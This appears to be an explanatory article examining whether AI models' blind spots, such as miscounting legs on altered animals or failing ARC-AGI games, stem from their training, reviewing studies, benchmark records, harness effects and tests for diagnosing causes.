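# Do AI systems' blind spots come from their training? The evidence, and how to diagnose a failure

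## What counts as a blind spot, and how training could cause one

A blind spot in an AI system is a failure that recurs across many inputs of one kind, on a task that the system's general ability suggests it should manage. For example, models that write working software will miscount the objects in a photograph, or return a string of the wrong length when asked for an exact length. One explanation, the training explanation, is that each blind spot comes from something that the model's inputs, training data or rewards left out or over-represented. If this is right, developers could foresee failures by looking at what a model learned from, and repair them by supplying what was missing.

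A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, often answers "four" when shown a picture of a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added one leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals and asked five leading models of that year to count the legs. The models were right about 2% of the time, and nearly all the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, and found that they were right on only about half of a similar set of altered pictures.

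A model's output usually contains an element of chance, so a single wrong answer is little evidence of a blind spot. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini, an OpenAI model, five times over their whole benchmark, which also covers altered logos, flags and game boards. On average, it answered 19.5% of the questions correctly per run. If every answer were an independent draw at that rate, at least one of the five attempts would be right on 1 − (1 − 0.195)⁵ of the questions, or about 66%. The actual figure was 30%, which shows that the errors were concentrated on particular questions rather than spread at random.

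Missing knowledge is harder to rule out. The five models named every subject in the unaltered pictures and gave the right counts, so they had the facts about dogs. But a model can get an ordinary dog right from memory without looking at its legs, so a perfect score on those pictures does not show that it can count. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore kept most of their counts small, where counting ability is least likely to be the obstacle, and examined the wrong answers. About three-quarters of them gave the usual number. A model that was only bad at counting would give a wider range of wrong answers.

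A wrong answer might also come from an ambiguous question. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about the species rather than the animal pictured. Vo and colleagues used two neutral wordings and threw out debatable images. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy across the benchmark by less than two points. People count the legs almost perfectly when given two seconds with the picture. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of filter to a broader collection, *Blind-Spots-Bench*. They asked students on a graduate AI course for questions that looked easy for people and that leading chatbots had failed. They then cut about 287 submissions to 235 by removing duplicates and questions too hard for people or too easy for models, and reworded the ambiguous ones. Because the students went looking for failures, a collection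 like this can show where models fail but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

### How the models are built and trained

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be one token, while a rare word may be split into several. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text more probable. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the data. Each occurrence counts once, so frequent patterns dominate the sum and a pattern that never occurs adds nothing to it.

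A typical VLM adds two parts to a language model. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and an adapter converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for its tokens. The adapter is often just a single linear map (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*). Developers usually pretrain the encoder and the language model separately, then train the combination on images paired with text. Vo and colleagues call this late fusion, and contrast it with early fusion, in which the model learns from text and images together from the start. Under late fusion, the language model has already trained on many sentences about four-legged dogs before it receives any pictures of dogs.

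Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on demonstrations of good answers, on human preferences between answers, or on tasks whose answers a program can check. The last two usually provide a reward, which is a score that training pushes the model to raise. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't depend on how the model reached that answer. For example, a model asked to count an ordinary dog's legs gets the same score for "four" whether it counted them or remembered that dogs have four.

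### Three routes from training to failure

The first way training could cause a blind spot is by leaving out a modality, which is a kind of input such as text, images, sound or bodily movement. A model trained only on text has descriptions of dogs but no images of them. A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images too, but not on touch or movement through a room. One modality can't fully replace another because each carries different information. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of a picture filled with a single colour and captioned "green". The caption leaves out the exact shade, which can't be recovered from the caption alone.

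Missing or skewed data can also cause blind spots within a modality that the model has. Sometimes the relevant examples are absent or very scarce. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) attributes VLMs' weak counting and spatial reasoning to reporting bias, which is people's tendency to leave out of captions what seems too obvious to mention. Sometimes the examples are plentiful but lopsided. Suppose, for illustration, that one dog photograph in 10,000 shows an unusual number of legs. A model that ignores the legs and always says "four" is then wrong once in 10,000 times, so learning to check the legs would barely improve its pretraining score.

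The remaining way training may cause a blind spot is by rewarding the wrong behaviour. If human raters prefer confident answers, or an automatic checker accepts answers that a shortcut can produce, post-training strengthens the confidence or the shortcut. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) trained VLMs to judge finished board games under either the usual rule, where for example three in a row wins at tic-tac-toe, or the inverse rule, where it loses. Training on one rule improved the models on that rule and made them worse on its opposite. This happened with demonstrations as well as with rewards, so the result shows that post-training can create a lopsided skill, but not that rewards in particular are the cause.

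Any or all of these routes could have produced the answer "four" for the five-legged dog. Text associates dogs with four legs, photographs overwhelmingly show four, and a reward based on ordinary photographs would never penalise the habit of answering "four".

### Rival explanations

A blind spot could also come from the network's architecture, meaning its layout, rather than its training. An encoder that compresses a picture into a limited set of vectors might lose a thin leg regardless of what the training pictures showed. This looks unlikely to be the main cause in the dog example. Vo and colleagues could still read the leg count from the encoder's output in one small open VLM, and Moondream-2B, a small VLM trained explicitly to count, got about three-quarters of the altered animals right.

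Tokenisation matters more for text. A language model receives "strawberry" as one or a few chunks rather than ten letters, so it has to learn the spelling of each chunk indirectly. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain failures at character-level tasks such as producing a string of an exact length. This cause isn't entirely separate from the data, though, because developers usually derive the list of tokens from the letter sequences that occur most often in a body of text.

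A third possible cause is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. CLIP, a model whose vision encoder many VLMs reuse, learned by matching each image to its own caption among the other captions in a batch. If no other caption in the batch mentions a dog, the word "dog" is enough to find the match, and training doesn't reward the model for also representing the number of legs. Kamath and colleagues, who favour the data explanation, cite some researchers who think this task is too easy and others who think a score computed over the whole image teaches too little about its parts. On either view, a different objective could have taught the model more from the same data.

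The evidence is mixed on whether blind spots arise because models are too small. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in most families of open models. In the two open families that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger version gave the stereotyped answer more often than the smaller one. Santelmo and colleagues saw no consistent gain from size within a family. Some of this disagreement may come from the different tasks and models, but the results give little reason to expect that increasing size alone will remove blind spots.

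Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and settings that draw out what a model can do, and a failure of elicitation can look just like a missing ability. In Alam's board games, before any extra training, 14 VLMs averaged 14.6 percentage points lower under the inverse rules than under the usual ones, on identical finished boards. When he replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with invented tags, the gap shrank to 2.3 points. The weights had not changed, so the models could already apply the inverse rules nearly as well as the usual ones. Training may still explain why the ordinary prompt fails to draw out this ability. The word "winner" presumably pulls the models towards the usual rule because that rule is so common in the training text.

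It is hard to tell which factor matters by comparing models, mostly because the factors change together. A new commercial model typically differs from the last one in its data, size, objective and post-training, and its developer seldom publishes the data. Even careful academic comparisons have this problem. Gideoni and colleagues built 37 VLMs on vision encoders that shared an architecture but differed in their pretraining objective. The VLMs whose image and text vectors were more similar in structure tended to do better on tests of known VLM failures. Sharing an architecture largely rules it out as the explanation, but the comparison doesn't cleanly separate objective from data, since an encoder that learns to classify images normally trains on labelled pictures and one that learns to match captions needs captions.

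### The weak and strong versions, and three tests

Everything a network does depends on weights learned in training, so in one sense its failures always come from training. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that something specific was missing or over-represented in training, and that changing it would have changed the failure.

The claim that blind spots come from training has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that training contributes to many blind spots, alongside other causes. The strong version is that what training left out is enough to predict which blind spots a model will have, and that supplying it is enough to repair them. Anyone defending the strong version has to name what was missing from training before seeing the failure, since almost any error will fit some omission chosen afterwards. If a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, for example,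 the omission could be pictures of five-legged dogs, pictures of altered animals in general, or practice at counting when the answer is surprising. Supplying what was missing also has to fix the failure. When Kamath and colleagues gave a VLM extra training on a mixture rich in counting examples, its counting score rose by less than five points and stayed far below that of people. This result fits the weak version better than the strong one, although a short round of extra training may be a poor substitute for pretraining on better data.

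A causal claim of either strength should pass three tests. The first is that errors should rise as the relevant training data falls. If models fail on five-legged dogs because their training pictures include too few unusual animals, they should fail less on kinds of oddity that appear more often in those pictures. This test is the easiest to run, because it needs only a count of the data and a set of scores. It is also the easiest for a false claim to pass, because things that people rarely mention or photograph may also be harder in themselves. Negation, for instance, is scarce in captions, but it could be difficult for a model however often it appeared.

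If a gap in the training data causes a failure, changing the data should also change the error. Gideoni and colleagues trained a VLM on image–text pairs from which they had removed all mention of certain objects, such as pizzas and umbrellas. The vision encoder and the language model could each handle these objects separately, but the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, against 87.3% when the pairs mentioning them were kept. This proves that a gap in the data can produce a failure, but not that a failure found in an existing model came from such a gap. Adding data doesn't prove that either, because extra examples may fix a failure that had another cause. The claim that a gap caused a failure is much stronger when both removing and adding data support it than when only one does.

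Finally, unrelated abilities should not change. If a model trained without yellow objects gets worse at everything, the experimenter has damaged the model and learned little about yellow. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a design that checks for this. It removes every scene containing one concept, such as the colour yellow or the shape of a sphere, from the data that teaches a model to generate images. It then tests requests for that concept alongside a neutral control set, which uses the same sentence templates with values that remain in the training data. Experiments that add data need a similar control. Kamath and colleagues compared their counting mixture with an equally large set that had far fewer counting examples, so extra training alone could not explain the gain. The control must also be unrelated to what was trained. In Alam's games, accuracy under the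 opposite rule fell after training on one rule, but the two rules are closely related, so the fall does not mean that the training did general damage. Checking for general damage would take a task that doesn't depend on who wins, such as reporting which squares a player occupies.

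## Known failures tracked across model generations

One way to test the training explanation is to give successive models the same questions and see which failures persist. If a blind spot comes from something missing in training, it should persist until developers supply what was missing. The record shows fairly well which failures have shrunk, but it is much weaker evidence of why they shrank, because so much else changes between one model and the next.

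### A collection of failures from October 2025

The 235 student questions in Blind-Spots-Bench date from October 2025. Santelmo and colleagues used them to test 38 models released between June 2025 and June 2026. Nearly half of the questions use only text, such as a request to repeat the number 12341234 exactly 31 times. Just over a third ask for a picture, such as a February calendar with 29 days. The rest show a picture and need an answer in words, such as which words someone has marked in a word-search puzzle.

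Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, graded every answer as right or wrong. It had a reference solution for each question, listing the conditions for a correct answer and the common mistakes, and it could run code to check details such as the length of a string. The researchers graded 88 text answers and 66 pictures themselves, and the model agreed with them on 96.6% of the text answers and 90.9% of the pictures. They found no substantial sign that it favoured Google's models. Because it misjudged nearly one picture in ten, small differences between image generators' scores are unreliable.

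The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, beat the best open ones by about ten percentage points on the text questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 84% right and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 83%, against 74% for GLM-5.2, the leading open model. On questions with a picture, the gap was 18 points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67% and the best open model at 49%. But there were only 43 of these questions, and each score has a standard error of six or seven points. Open models also did worse than closed models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten established text tests. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised some models for well-known tests and neglected less common tasks. That would make training the cause, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what the models were trained on.

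No category of task was impossible for every model. The lowest scores were on recognising attributes and patterns in pictures, where the best model was right 42% of the time, but this category has just six questions. The evidence on counting visible objects is firmer, with 21 questions, and no model reached 60%. Failures in spatial reasoning looked much less persistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 87.5% of those questions right when the answer was in words, up from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out eight months earlier. When image generators had to draw what a spatial question described, the best of them succeeded about 65% of the time.

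Models made four attempts at each question that needed a text answer, which helps to separate unreliable performance from a lasting failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all four times on about ten of the 108 text questions and ten of the 43 picture questions. These twenty or so questions are better candidates for blind spots than the ones it missed only some of the time, although four failed attempts can't prove that a model will never succeed.

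The scores also show why a collection of failures exaggerates later progress. The students chose questions that chatbots had failed, yet GPT-5, which was already two months old at the time, got 71% of the text questions right when Santelmo and colleagues tested it. Some of the original failures may have been unlucky answers, or the students may have used another model or weaker settings. Treating the starting score as zero would therefore credit newer models with too much improvement. It is fairer to compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. The score rose from 71% to 84% on text questions and from 38% to 59% on picture questions. This comparison may still favour the newer model slightly, because the students aimed their questions at the weaknesses of two older models.

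### The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI tests give a clearer record of failures that shrank. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had between two and ten members of the public try each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people solved each one. Every puzzle is therefore solvable without special training, though a typical person might not solve them all.

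*ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A system that repeatedly refined a model's answers reached 54%. By July 2026, a single model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The highest score in ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to November 2026, is 95.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. In less than a year, the share of puzzles that the best commercial model failed had fallen from 62% to about 4%.

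ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, uses turn-based games instead of puzzles. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the median for people who completed the same level. Although people can solve every game, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games. A score below 100% therefore doesn't by itself show that a model fails at something most people do well.

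Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 of these two models' replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and identified three kinds of failure. One was mistaking a new game for a game the model knew from its training data. This resembles the five-legged dog error, where a familiar pattern overrides what is in the picture. The game mistake is some of the more direct evidence here that blind spots come from training, though reading a model's reasoning can't establish what caused its moves.

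The scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up. The early scores are not strictly comparable. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, it changed the prompt to invite models to carry information forward, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. In the November results, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. These scores can't simply be added to the series either, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two set-ups, and the choice of set-up makes a large difference to the score.

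### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model the state of the game, passes the model's chosen action back, and controls how much of its earlier turns the model can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

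The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
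| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Most of Astra's shortfall on the Standard harness was a failure of elicitation. The weights were the same throughout, so the lower scores don't show that Astra lacked the knowledge or ability to work out the games.

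OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests on Astra also support this finding. The harness does not explain the whole gap between the models, since Sol remained far below Astra even with both settings on. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the common comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a new model with that of a new harness. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

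ARC Prize still has reasons to report the Standard score. Using the same minimal harness for every company's models makes them easier to compare, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On this view, a model that keeps poor notes has a real weakness, even if it can work out the games.

Training could also explain part of that weakness. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, so they may have had much less practice at writing notes good enough to replace that reasoning when a harness discards it. To test this, a developer could train a model with its reasoning discarded after each action and see whether its Standard score improved more than its Provider Adapter score.

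### Simple geometry and the failures that remain

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested whether leading VLMs of the time could tell if two circles overlapped, count how often two lines crossed and identify the circled letter in a word. The models often failed at these tasks, which people find trivial. Without a retest of newer models on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the failure persists. The ARC-AGI record doesn't show this, and *ColorBlindnessEval* (2025) mentions the 2024 tests but examines a different skill, reading numbers in patterns of coloured dots.

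Blind-Spots-Bench gives the best indication of which failures remained in the first half of 2026. Its scores for counting objects and recognising patterns suggest that models still had trouble with fine visual detail. Results on the altered animal pictures described earlier support this, since a mostly newer group of models got only about half of them right. Neither result establishes whether the newest systems still have this trouble. Santelmo and colleagues tested nothing released after June 2026, so they did not cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that a model can see fine detail either, because a harness can send the game as text, as OpenAI's did, and the model then doesn't need to see the grid.

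### Why the record does not reveal a cause

A score may improve because the newer model is larger, although size alone did not reliably help on Blind-Spots-Bench. It may also improve because the developer trained the model on similar tasks. Keeping the test secret doesn't rule this out, because a company could generate thousands of grid puzzles or small games without seeing a test item.

Tools also improve performance. ARC Prize awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to The Duck, an entry that uses a small open model and plays each game by writing and running Python code. Astra wrote its own maze solver and combat planner when ARC Prize tested it in a separate harness that allowed code. These results measure the model and the tools together. Tools can also introduce new errors. With code execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nine points on the text questions in Blind-Spots-Bench, while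 GPT-5.4 lost five. Santelmo and colleagues examined some of the failures and found that models often wrote correct code but copied the input into it incorrectly.

Leaked test items can also raise scores. Santelmo and colleagues have published their questions and warn that developers could train future models to overfit them. ARC Prize reduces this risk by taking its main scores from unpublished puzzles and games. But testing a commercial model usually means sending those items to the developer's servers, so the protection partly depends on the developer not training on them.

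These possibilities make the rise on ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to nearly 100% in eight months, hard to interpret from scores alone. ARC Prize designed the games to be unfamiliar, so someone who held the strong version of the training explanation might have expected models to keep failing until they had suitable practice. The rise is evidence against the strong version if developers gave the later models no relevant practice, but evidence for it if they trained the models on many other games.

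Persistent failures are just as ambiguous. Counting objects has stayed difficult across several generations, which may be because captions rarely mention exact numbers. But successive models may also share a type of vision encoder, a training objective or a way of dividing text into tokens, and any of these could explain the failure. A failure may even persist because no developer thought it worth fixing. Persistence is a good reason to investigate a task, but it isn't evidence for missing data over the other explanations.

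### Telling a general repair from a narrow one

New variants can at least show how far an improvement extends. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses this approach to test 15 VLMs on classic visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model that recognises the illusion can answer "equal" from memory. If the experimenter makes one line longer, that answer becomes wrong, and the model has to use the picture to answer correctly. The study examines whether models change their answers when the picture contradicts the remembered one, and whether they keep their answers under other changes to the picture and the prompt.

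The same method would work for any task that a new model appears to have mastered. After the model's training had ended, the experimenter would write new questions that kept the task and difficulty the same but changed the details. Some would have the usual answer and others a different one. People would also answer the new questions, to check that they were no harder than the originals. If the model does well only on the original questions, it has probably memorised them or learned something specific to them. If it also does well on new questions with the usual answer but fails the others, it has probably learned the usual answer rather than how to do the task. Doing well on all the questions would suggest that the failure has been fixed more broadly.

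The test needs enough questions to detect a difference. Suppose a model gets 90% of 100 original questions right and 80% of 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100), or 5 percentage points, so a 10-point drop is barely distinguishable from chance. The six pattern-recognition questions in Blind-Spots-Bench are too few to detect a drop that small. The experimenter must also keep the prompt, tools and harness the same, or they may mistake a change in elicitation for a change in ability.

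The Decoder describes a narrow repair from testing with Duke University. With a harness hand-crafted for ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the strategy built into the harness did not transfer. By contrast, the settings in the Provider Adapter manage the model's memory without containing a strategy for any particular game, and they helped Astra across the whole unpublished set. François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, made a similar distinction in The Decoder's coverage of the dispute over OpenAI's settings. He would allow general features of a company's service but not a harness built for the benchmark.

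Even a fix that works on new questions of one kind may not carry over to a related task. In ARC Prize's results for October and November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 5.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games. A high score on unfamiliar puzzles is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar games. These gaps don't prove that the developers trained narrowly for the puzzles, because the games also require exploration and a long memory.

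## Tests that change one thing and watch the error

Puzzles and games differ in many ways, so if a model scores worse on one, we can't tell why from the scores alone. A matched pair avoids this problem by using two test items that differ only in the feature under study, which for blind spots is usually how familiar the case is. Counting legs takes the same skill whether a picture shows an ordinary dog or the same dog with a fifth leg added, but "four" is right only for the ordinary dog. If a model does much worse on the altered dog, the cause can't be something that affects both pictures equally, such as a confusing question.

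The wrong answers help narrow down the cause. If the model relies on a learned expectation, most of its wrong answers should be "four". If it has trouble seeing or counting the legs, its wrong answers should be spread over several numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter tests two models on 100 ordinary dogs and 100 five-legged dogs. As a control, they add 100 drawings of four plain posts and 100 drawings of five, because posts have no usual number. All the figures in this table are invented:

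| Invented results, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dogs: right | 96 | 96 |
| Five-legged dogs: right | 40 | 40 |
| Five-legged dogs: answered "four" | 54 | 22 |
| Five-legged dogs: other wrong answers | 6 | 38 |
| Four posts: right | 95 | 94 |
| Five posts: right | 89 | 42 |

Both models lose 56 points when the dogs gain a leg. Model A answers "four" in 54 of its 60 errors, but loses only 6 points when the drawings gain a post. The other 50 points are specific to dogs, and are most naturally explained by a learned expectation that dogs have four legs. Model B answers "four" in only 22 of its 60 errors and loses 52 points when the drawings gain a post, so its main problem is counting to five, whatever the picture shows.

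The posts matter because a model that overlooks one of five legs answers "four", and so does a model that relies on the usual number. Removing a leg instead of adding one also distinguishes these errors. On a three-legged dog, a model that overlooks a leg answers "two", while a model that relies on the usual number still answers "four".

Even a clear result doesn't reveal which part of training, if any, gave Model A its expectation.

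### Altered animals and logos

The results for the altered animals described earlier showed a pattern like Model A's, but more extreme. Across the five models that Vo and colleagues tested, 94% of answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. The researchers also altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. The models counted the parts of these logos correctly 6% of the time and gave the usual number 93% of the time.

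Some of the failure on logos may still come from difficulty seeing small details. The models were right on 18% of the shoe logos but fewer than 1% of the car logos, which usually take up much less of the picture. But tripling the images' width and height raised accuracy over the whole benchmark only from 15% to 18%, so a lack of fine detail probably wasn't the main problem.

One part of the benchmark complicates the training explanation. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed a single cell and asked about it. The models were right 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers matched what the surrounding pattern implied. The researchers had invented the grids, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The models may have learned a general habit of assuming that patterns continue, but wrong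 answers that match the expected one don't prove that a model memorised a fact.

Expectations are hard to weaken by changing the prompt. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by less than three points. Naming the subject in the question (for example, "the left Nike shoe" instead of "the left shoe") lowered the average accuracy of the two models tested by nearly five points.

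Stronger hints revealed more. Vo and colleagues showed two models a four-legged and a five-legged animal, each labeled with its number of legs, and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Nearly four-fifths of its answers were some other wrong number, so the expectation had masked a second problem that was not visible in the original errors.

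The same hints raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%, but this doesn't establish that the model could count the legs once the expectation was removed. Of the 91 test animals, 68 had five legs, like the altered animal in the example, so a model that always answered "five" would have scored 75%.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an altered animal had the usual number of legs. The models correctly said no only 25% of the time. When shown the ordinary and altered animals side by side, they said the numbers of legs differed only 12% of the time. These results are weaker evidence than they look because VLMs tend to answer "yes" regardless of the question, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions.

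### Results on newer models

The pattern has weakened in newer models but is still easy to find. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 31% of Vo and colleagues' counting questions right, compared with 20% for the best of the original five models. Its progress was uneven, and it was right on 85% of the altered chess positions but on fewer than 5% of the altered animals.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models from 2026 on 554 matched pairs of pictures showing animals, vehicles, logos and other subjects. Each pair had an ordinary picture and an altered version with the same viewpoint, lighting and background. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 97%, but scored only 48% on the altered ones. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B did better on the altered pictures, at 65%. A high score on familiar cases is therefore a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar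 ones.

About three-quarters of the errors gave the usual number, far more than expected by chance. The main test had four answer options, so a model choosing randomly among the three wrong ones would pick the usual number about a third of the time. When the models had to supply a number themselves, about 74% of their errors still gave the usual number.

When the researchers removed a part from a picture, about 65% of all answers gave the usual number, compared with 22% to 36% when they added parts. A model that had overlooked a leg would have answered too low, but these answers were too high. This is the best evidence in the study that the models filled in missing parts based on what they expected to see. The models might instead have assumed that the missing leg was out of sight, although the researchers checked that the edited area was fully visible.

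The picture seems to trigger the expectation more than the wording does. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal", the results hardly changed. Vo and colleagues did find that adding names had an effect, but mostly for chess boards and flags. For animals, where accuracy was already close to zero, adding the name made no difference.

Warning the models that some images might be altered raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 53.8%. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test, so the scores may understate what the models can do. But turning it on for four open models raised their average accuracy by only about four points.

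*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on a wider range of questions, including some on brain scans. GPT-5 fell from 78% on ordinary images to 47% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 71% to 47%. These figures are harder to interpret because the main prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, so they tested resistance to a misleading suggestion as well as reliance on memory. The models also got more than a fifth of the ordinary questions wrong, so familiarity wasn't their only problem.

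Sun and colleagues gave the models crops or enlarged views of the relevant part of the picture, or drew a box around it, without adding any words that gave away the answer. If the models failed because the detail was too small to see, enlarging it should have helped most of them. Crops and enlarged views did help the closed models, but they had little effect on several of the open models or made them worse.

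### Ciphers and altered rules

Researchers can run the same kind of test on text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the task, the input or the correct answer is improbable, even where probability is irrelevant to the task. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding steps are identical. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

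This is better evidence for the training explanation than most results on altered pictures, because the researchers named the weakness before they looked for it. It doesn't establish the strong version of that explanation, since they predicted which of two cases would be harder but didn't change the training to see if the gap closed. The cipher result could also reflect a sensible way to correct mistakes, because someone who has decoded most of an ordinary sentence can guess the remaining letters from what is probable.

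McCoy and colleagues published a follow-up in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still scored higher and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues kept each task but changed its rules. They asked GPT-4 and other models to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 equals 100, and to judge chess openings with the knights' and bishops' starting squares swapped. Across 11 tasks, the models showed some ability under the altered rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones.

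Developers have long since replaced these models, and a newer one that can run code could do the ciphers and the base-9 sums exactly. But Alam showed with board games in 2026 that familiar rules still affect models' performance. Most of the gap in those games closed when he replaced "winner" and "loser" with invented words, so an altered-rules test can measure the influence of familiar words as much as the ability to reason under a new rule.

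### Shape and texture

Tests can also vary the visual cues in a picture. People recognise a cat mostly from its overall shape, but a network could learn to recognise cats from fur alone if that shape and fur nearly always appear together in photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CNNs build up their analysis of an image from small patches. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started only from objects and textures that all four networks could recognise, so a network's failure to name the shape couldn't come from never having learned the object.

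People nearly always named the shape. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), the networks favoured the texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on their architecture. The experimenters showed people each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, to keep them from studying the image and reasoning about it.

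In September 2026, a team led by Biyu He at New York University published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the team, which included Mugihiko Kato, altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks. Some images were black silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which keeps its details but destroys the overall outline. The networks did consistently worse than people when only the silhouette was available. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) quotes Biyu He as saying that no model fully reproduced the human pattern.

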